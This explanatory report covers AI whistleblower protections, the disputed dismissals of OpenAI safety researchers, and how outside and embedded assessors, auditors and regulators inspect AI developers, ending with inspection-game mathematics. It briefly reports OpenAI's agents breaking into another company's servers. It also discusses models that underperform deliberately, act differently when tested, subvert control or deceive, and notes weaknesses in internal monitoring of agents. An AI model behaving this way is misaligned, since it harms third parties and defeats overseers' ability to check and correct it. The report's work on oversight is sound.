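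Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public or to national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in late August 2026.

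Federal action could also remove protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, such a law might suspend SB 53's protections before anything replaced them. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it applies to every industry, but without SB 53's duties there would be fewer violations to report.

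| Law | People covered | Conduct covered | Recipient | Reward | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law | Government, superior, or colleague who can investigate | None | Lawsuit; fine up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or qualified colleague | None | As above |
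| New York | Employees and contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Superior or public body | None | Lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Illinois | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Superior or government agency | None | Lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, board members and affected relatives | Breaches of EU law | Internal channel or authority; the public as a last resort | None required | Varies by member state |
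| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; the defense-bill version adds contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger, including to national security | Superior or government | None | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

None of these laws pays whistleblowers, so at best they restore what a whistleblower has lost.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

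Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their equity. The agreements lasted for life and covered even criticism based entirely on public facts. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, later told a Senate committee that signatories also could not tell anyone they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. When the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologized and promised to remove them. Lawyers for some of the employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations. The employees had to base a complaint about AI safety on securities law because no whistleblower law covered AI safety.

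In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after every other route had failed.

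SB 53 later provided part of this, notably the anonymous channel and the reports to the board. It does not protect anyone who goes public, even when danger is imminent. The Public Press adds that the law does not address equity clawbacks, the threat that had kept OpenAI's former employees quiet.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in the same period suggests that reporting internally can be risky too. According to his account, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he shared a memo about weak security with OpenAI's board after a major security incident and received an official warning for it. He later heard that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned. This is his side of a dispute. If it is accurate, section 1102.5 would have helped him only if the weak security broke a law.

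### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, four months after the open letter. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of AIWI's 2025 campaign, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral among the developers that still had no public policy. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic has since published a policy. Before it came out, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he particularly welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish because neither a regulator nor a scandal had forced it.

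Internal channels matter because insiders tend to try them first. AIWI's appeal cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first raised their concerns inside the company. That figure covers only successful cases, and only about half of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample began internally. At either rate, a poor internal channel will lose or delay many tips.

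A company can publish a whistleblowing policy and still have a poor reporting channel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored eight of them in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). None earned points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days or for giving the reporter a right to appeal. Only one earned any points for promising feedback within three months, and two earned points for having independent investigators with enough expertise and resources. These scores may have changed since November 2025, particularly because SB 53 now requires monthly updates from large developers.

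The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own and gave no reason for that. Google's general code of conduct, which includes a clause against retaliation and extends to the wider workforce, covered Google DeepMind's employees, and Google described further safeguards privately in a survey. A Google DeepMind engineer might therefore have had better protection than someone grading the company from public documents could tell. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* reviewed what seven labs disclose and found wide differences in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of whoever reviews a report.

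The last of these is perhaps the most important. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal reporting process but does not define "reasonable", so a company could apparently let its own lawyers run it, despite the conflict of interest that Transformer described at OpenAI.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager.

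OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on October 9, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

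The researchers reject this. In a four-page letter published on October 8, they denied dealing improperly with METR and denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model to The Information. Each also described what the company had told them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
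- Balesni had been negotiating a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports his claim that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.
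- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, she said, and had failed to remove it when she asked. According to Koch, she says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

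On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested answers by November 13. None of the information they requested was public at the time. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and if the messages are gone, neither side may be able to prove whether there was a leak. Korbak's account conflicts with OpenAI's statement to Fortune on one checkable point, whether his communication with METR was a reason for firing him.

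California law might not help the three researchers even if their account is correct. METR and Redwood Research are not government agencies and have no authority over OpenAI's employees, so neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers disclosures to them. The researchers would probably have to show that OpenAI punished them for concerns they raised inside the company, and that those concerns involved a violation of law or a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not protect evaluators such as METR's staff if a developer retaliates against them for going to the authorities.

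The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, were making remaining employees afraid to speak. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Nobody has measured whether employees now report less. Any such effect would not depend on which side is right, because colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke cannot tell how to avoid breaking it. OpenAI could reduce the fear by stating the rule, even if it kept the evidence private.

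### Trade secrets and secure recipients

AI companies have good reasons to control what their employees disclose. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights or training methods by hiring someone who had access to them. A public warning about a dangerous ability might also help criminals or a hostile state reproduce it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that companies had raised such concerns with Wiener's team. He argued that if too many people qualify for protection, more will misuse it.

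The usual way to protect secrets is to limit who may receive a report. In its guide to drafting such laws, the Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting any good-faith report of a substantial and specific danger, but only if it goes to a government office or hotline that can handle secrets securely. Bullock and Arnold argue that this would also benefit companies, because their secrets would be less likely to reach competitors.

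This reply largely answers the objection. If a secure office receives the report, a contractor's tip exposes no more than an employee's, and a tip about a risk to 40 people exposes no more than one about a risk to 60. Concern for trade secrets is therefore a reason to restrict who receives reports, but a weak reason to exclude contractors or set a high threshold, as SB 53 does. Letting more people report could lead to more mistaken reports, and companies could then spend more time answering investigations, but this would not expose their secrets.

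Federal trade-secret law would need to change as well. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who tells California's Attorney General about a catastrophic risk that involves no such violation could have a good legal claim if she is fired for it and still face a trade-secret suit. She might argue that the suit was itself retaliation.

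The larger difficulty is that California has no such office. The Attorney General's hotline does not guarantee confidentiality, and the Institute for Law & AI says that the state's agencies still need access to specialist expertise. If the law sends every report to a single recipient who cannot understand it or act on it, it will protect the secrets but also shield the company from scrutiny.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best argument for protecting some public disclosures. The company gave them up under pressure from the press, when the law offered its employees little protection. Publishing those agreements would not have helped a competitor build a model or a criminal misuse one. A statute could reasonably require that technical details go to a secure office, while protecting people who publicly reveal the terms of a contract, an instruction to keep quiet or a broken promise to run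 a test.

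## What an inspection of an AI developer involves

An inspector can find a skipped safety test that no employee has reported, but only with enough access to notice that it is missing. No standard procedure exists yet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI says there are no standards for assessors who work inside an AI company. In most examinations so far, the company and the assessors agreed on what to examine, the company gave the assessors access to some of its records and models, the assessors ran tests and asked questions, and the company read a draft of the report before publication.

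### Choosing what to examine

Assessors may look at one model, one claim about that model, or the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal by authors from more than two dozen organisations, argues for assessing the whole company. A model can pass all its tests and still be dangerous if the company guards the weights badly or its managers ignore warnings. Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

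*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes guidance that OpenAI published in September. The guidance centers on "safety claims". A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, along with the conditions under which it holds. A "safety case" combines several of these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewarded the model for deception.

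Assessors can check a specific claim more thoroughly than a general assurance that a company is careful. But the company usually picks which claims they check. The lab that skipped its cyber tests during a two-month training run could invite assessors to examine only its defences against theft and might pass that inspection.

### Gaining access

Assessors draw on four main kinds of evidence, and each leaves something open.

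| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as test reports and minutes | What the company decided and wrote down | Whether the documents are complete and true |
| Staff interviews | Why people made a decision, and which records to ask for | Whether someone is mistaken or holding back |
| Models and checkpoints (saved versions from during training) | What a given version can do when assessors test it | How staff used it, and whether the company ran its own tests |
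| Computer logs | Whether and when a test, a training run or a copy of the weights took place | What managers intended, and anything done on systems without logs |

In the skipped-test example, the documents might include the promise to run the tests but nothing about what happened next. With checkpoints from March and April, assessors could run the tests themselves and learn that the model was becoming dangerous. The logs would show that nobody at the lab had run them. An interview might be the only way to find out that a manager had told staff to wait until after the launch.

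Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it published the paper. Its point about testing only the final version is still hard to dispute, because a test in the week before release cannot prevent something a model did two months earlier.

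### Running the tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's earlier practice of giving some outside organisations early checkpoints and letting those working on cyber and biological risks test models with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what a model can do, and tests with them measure how well the safeguards limit it. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Reading it can reveal deliberate underperformance that might not be apparent from the answers alone.

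Some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a criminal could achieve with it. Few outside organisations have the computers or expertise to repeat this. OpenAI instead showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. A review like this costs less than a new experiment and can improve the company's work, but the assessors have to trust that the company reported its data correctly.

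Assessors can test a company's safeguards as well as its models. METR's *Updates* reports that tests of safeguards found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Tests of a model are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

### Reaching a finding

An assessor can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research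 before fully automating it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A summary saying only that METR agreed would have left out most of what it found.

### Redaction

A company may remove material from an assessor's report for the same good reasons that it limits what employees disclose. But it could also do so to hide an embarrassing finding, so the terms governing what it can remove are very important.

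A developer's broadest power over an assessor is a veto over what it publishes. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from contracts requiring assessors to get its written approval before publishing research. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor would need permission even to tell readers what kinds of information it had to withhold.

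Under a narrower arrangement, the company can remove confidential details but cannot stop publication, and the assessor can disclose the removals. METR worked on terms like these for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

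These redactions meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgement on the points where METR was least sure. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain what it meant. Outside experts could have offered other interpretations if they had seen it.

One partial solution is to send the full report to people who can keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving an unredacted copy to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Regulators are the most useful recipients, because a board may share the executives' reasons for staying quiet.

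### Publication and follow-up

OpenAI's September guidance would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes its findings. This delay makes sense for a security flaw but less sense for a missing safety test, because publishing that a test is missing would not help an attacker, and waiting would mostly spare the company embarrassment.

Follow-up after an inspection has so far been voluntary. METR criticised Anthropic's February report, then published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so that readers could see what had changed after the criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR intends to repeat the exercise. But it cannot order any of these companies to fix a fault or stop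 a training run.

Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They propose that every finding include its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For instance, a finding about a model's hacking ability might expire once the company trains the model further.

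### Four levels of assurance

The value of a favourable report depends on how much the auditors had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much that was.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal describes this as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model from the two-month run and report that it can break into computer systems. But if the company presented an older model's test results as the new model's, the auditor might well believe them.

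At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The proposal makes this a near-term goal for the leading developers. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the lab's test reports with its computer logs and notice that no test ran in March or April. A lab determined to deceive could still falsify the logs or train a model on computers the auditor did not know about.

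At AAL-3, auditors take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is possible yet. To be sure that a company had no secret training run, an auditor would presumably have to account for all of its computing hardware without exposing the secrets on it. The proposal calls on governments, philanthropists and the companies to fund research on this problem.

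The inspections possible today are therefore much better at catching careless or overconfident companies than dishonest ones. They are still valuable, because many dangerous decisions probably begin with ordinary mistakes, as the miscounted survey answer appears to be. But a company that knows it is breaking a rule has a reason to hide the evidence, and an insider's tip may then be the only way to learn where to look.

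Labels like these could also give false comfort if auditors awarded them too easily. A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal therefore calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American accounting firms and can bar them from the work. Some of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already carry out such assessments and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, so they may be more optimistic about private auditors than people who prefer government inspectors.

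### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. The argument had eight main claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another was that a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment that ran through all of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The report also claimed that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

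If one of these claims is false, the others can partly make up for it. A model that cannot hide what it does may be safe even if its aims are bad, and it matters less whether the monitoring works if the model's aims are good. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion while doubting several of the arguments for it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did roughly this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For this work they saw only the internal version of the report and had no access to the models, logs or staff. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but had to assume that Anthropic had described the evidence accurately.

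Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because models become more capable with each generation. The main reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion in July could disappear within a few releases, even if nothing else at the company got worse.

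They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewing even a single internal document can correct the impression that a company's publications give.

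A short calculation shows why the doubt about the methods matters so much. Let h be the chance, before anyone investigates, that the risk is high. Let m be the chance that an investigation misses a high risk and reports it as low, and s the chance that it correctly reports a low risk as low. After a report of low risk, the chance that the risk is in fact high is

h·m / (h·m + (1 − h)·s)

Suppose the prior chance of high risk, h, is 10 percent, and the chance of a reassuring report when risk is low, s, is 95 percent. If the methods miss one high risk in ten, a reassuring report lowers the chance of high risk from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. If they miss six in ten, it falls only to about 6.6 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a careful reader can agree that the risk is probably low and still learn little from a long report that says so.

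Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues said they made small changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a company's power to veto reviews makes the public record harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell how many others it has blocked.

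METR had far more access when it examined another section of the same report, on the automation of research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk in July had been low, but it thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. The two reviews dealt with different dangers, so they do not prove that more access leads to sharper findings. But a reviewer can seldom tell from a company's summary whether the company has reached its own warning threshold, and this matters to someone deciding whether to intervene.

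### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or longer and can follow up on anything unclear in the first round of documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

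Employee-like access is incomplete, since employees often see only their own team's work. Assessors also need to know what to ask for. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

OpenAI instead announced pilots with four organisations, each on a different subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16.

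| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
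| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information or ask for a delay |
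| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a scoped assessment in which the team will ask whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have done it during internal deployment, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Each question requires different evidence. The first requires training data, while the third requires records of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. A model could do well on the second question and still fail the third if it subverted control only outside tests.

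Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of an inspection. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests.

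OpenAI can ask any of the assessors to remove confidential information. According to Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company may ask it to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a considerable improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were themselves confidential.

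Transluce faces a stricter rule. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind outsiders know least about, but it cannot publish any results about such models. If Transluce found that one regularly deceived its users, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but not the public or, apparently, a regulator.

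### Does OpenAI's programme keep its promise?

On September 12, after details of the Hugging Face incident had alarmed people across the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Critics say the November pilots fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

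Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI runs them voluntarily and he thinks the partners are credible. But he too concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment, and he adds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI answers that embedded assessment is new, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

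The critics are right about the promise, because ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most colleagues about work. Whether the limits make an assessment worse depends on what is being assessed. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests without reading anyone's messages. An assessor looking for a broken safety commitment would miss a great deal without access to messages, because an instruction to postpone a test is more likely to appear in a chat than in a formal report. The approval rule could also discourage people from coming forward at a company that had dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for METR, about six weeks earlier.

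OpenAI's best argument is that a small pilot can reveal practical problems before the company exposes more of its secrets. That would justify a slow start, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September, and it will weaken if the later rounds are no broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with wider access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### What inspections cost

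Each additional person with access to a model or its training data gives thieves someone else to bribe, trick or hack. The assessor's own systems are also a target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

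Companies reduce this risk by having assessors work on site with company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Brundage and colleagues suggest two further methods. A few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material under a stricter secrecy agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary. The second method exposes less material, but the auditors then have to trust the system that writes the summary.

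An inspection probably takes less staff time than companies fear. If each of Apollo's six assessors needed two hours a week with a researcher at OpenAI, the four months would take about 200 hours of researchers' time. Someone must also collect the records and check the drafts for secrets. This is a small amount of work for a large company, but much of it may fall on the few people who understand a particular training run, often when they are busiest.

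The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve. Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work on four related questions at one company. Keeping a team the size of the pilot's at each of five developers all year would take 30 people, and they would cover only one kind of risk. METR already reviews Anthropic's reports, assesses models at OpenAI and ran the four-company exercise in early 2026. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so the main constraint may be less money than a shortage of people with the right skills, whom AI companies also want to hire.

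Relying on so few organisations is risky. If METR overlooks a certain kind of problem at one company, it may well overlook it at the others. Assessors also need companies to invite them back. An assessor that publishes a harsh report can lose its access, and other researchers will notice, even if the company never gives the report as a reason.

### Who can compel an inspection

Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the arrangements described so far voluntarily. Both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which pledges companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its pledge would face criticism but no penalty. OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The pledge is loose enough that both six weeks of limited access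 and a resident team with employee-like access can satisfy it. Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain also work with OpenAI by agreement.

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. If none took part, it could comply by saying so. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the law and can subpoena records while investigating, but this requires some reason to suspect a violation, so the power is most useful after a tip or an incident.

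New York's frontier AI law, like Illinois's, follows California's. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A published safety framework helps any inspector because it provides a written standard to compare with what the company did. But a developer that promises less gives inspectors less to check, just as it gives employees less to report.

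Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

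A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A fine of that size could outweigh the gain from skipping a test if the violation was likely to be detected.

These powers have limits too. The Act's articles on evaluation describe access to models and code but do not mention entering a company's offices, reading its staff's messages or interviewing engineers in person. The AI Office can ask questions in writing, but a written answer from a legal department may reveal much less than an interview with the person who ran the training. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so even a very dangerous model may fall outside them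 if its developer uses it only for its own research in California.

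## How the timing of inspections affects what they find

A developer that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, and can break the rules as soon as the inspectors leave. Surprise inspections avoid this, but they cost more to arrange, and an AI model can still detect that it is being tested.

Mathematicians and economists study timing with inspection games, which are models in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection Games* (1995) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s. In Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), the inspector wants to deter violations, maximize the chance of detecting any that still happen, and detect them soon. A schedule that is good for one of these aims can be poor for another.

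### How likely an inspection must be

Suppose a developer gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses F if inspectors catch it. If it obeys the rule, it gains and loses nothing. Inspectors visit during the violation with probability p, and a visit finds the violation with probability d. The developer's expected gain from the violation is

(1 − pd)g − pdF

This falls below zero, so that obeying pays better, once p is above

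g / (d(g + F))

If g is 100, F is 400 and d is 0.8, the threshold is 25 percent. If d falls to 0.4, the threshold rises to 50 percent. If d is below 0.2, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and the developer would break the rule even if it knew that inspectors were coming.

The formula assumes that a developer caught by inspectors loses its gain, for instance because the authority makes it withdraw the model. If the developer keeps the gain, the threshold in the first case rises from 25 to about 31 percent.

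Small fines can make deterrence impossible. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by skipping a test and, if caught, loses that gain and pays only SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The overall chance of detection, pd, would have to exceed 91 percent to deter it. Inspectors who find 80 percent of violations could not reach that with a single visit, whatever its date.

### Why the inspector should commit in advance

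In the basic game, each side chooses without knowing what the other will do. If the developer is going to obey, the authority would rather save the cost of a visit. If the authority is going to stay away, the developer would rather break the rule. Neither can settle on one choice, so both choose at random. The authority visits with a probability of 25 percent, which leaves the developer indifferent between obeying and breaking the rule, and the developer breaks the rule just often enough to make visits worth their cost. If a visit costs the authority 1, catching a violation is worth 20 to it, and d is 0.8, the developer breaks the rule about 6 percent of the time (1 / (0.8 × 20)). A higher fine lets the authority visit less often but does not change how often the developer breaks the rule.

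Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a better strategy called "inspector leadership", from the mathematician Michael Maschler. The authority announces its inspection probability in advance and sticks to it. If the developer knows the probability is 26 percent, its best response is to always obey. The authority inspects about as often as before but faces no violations.

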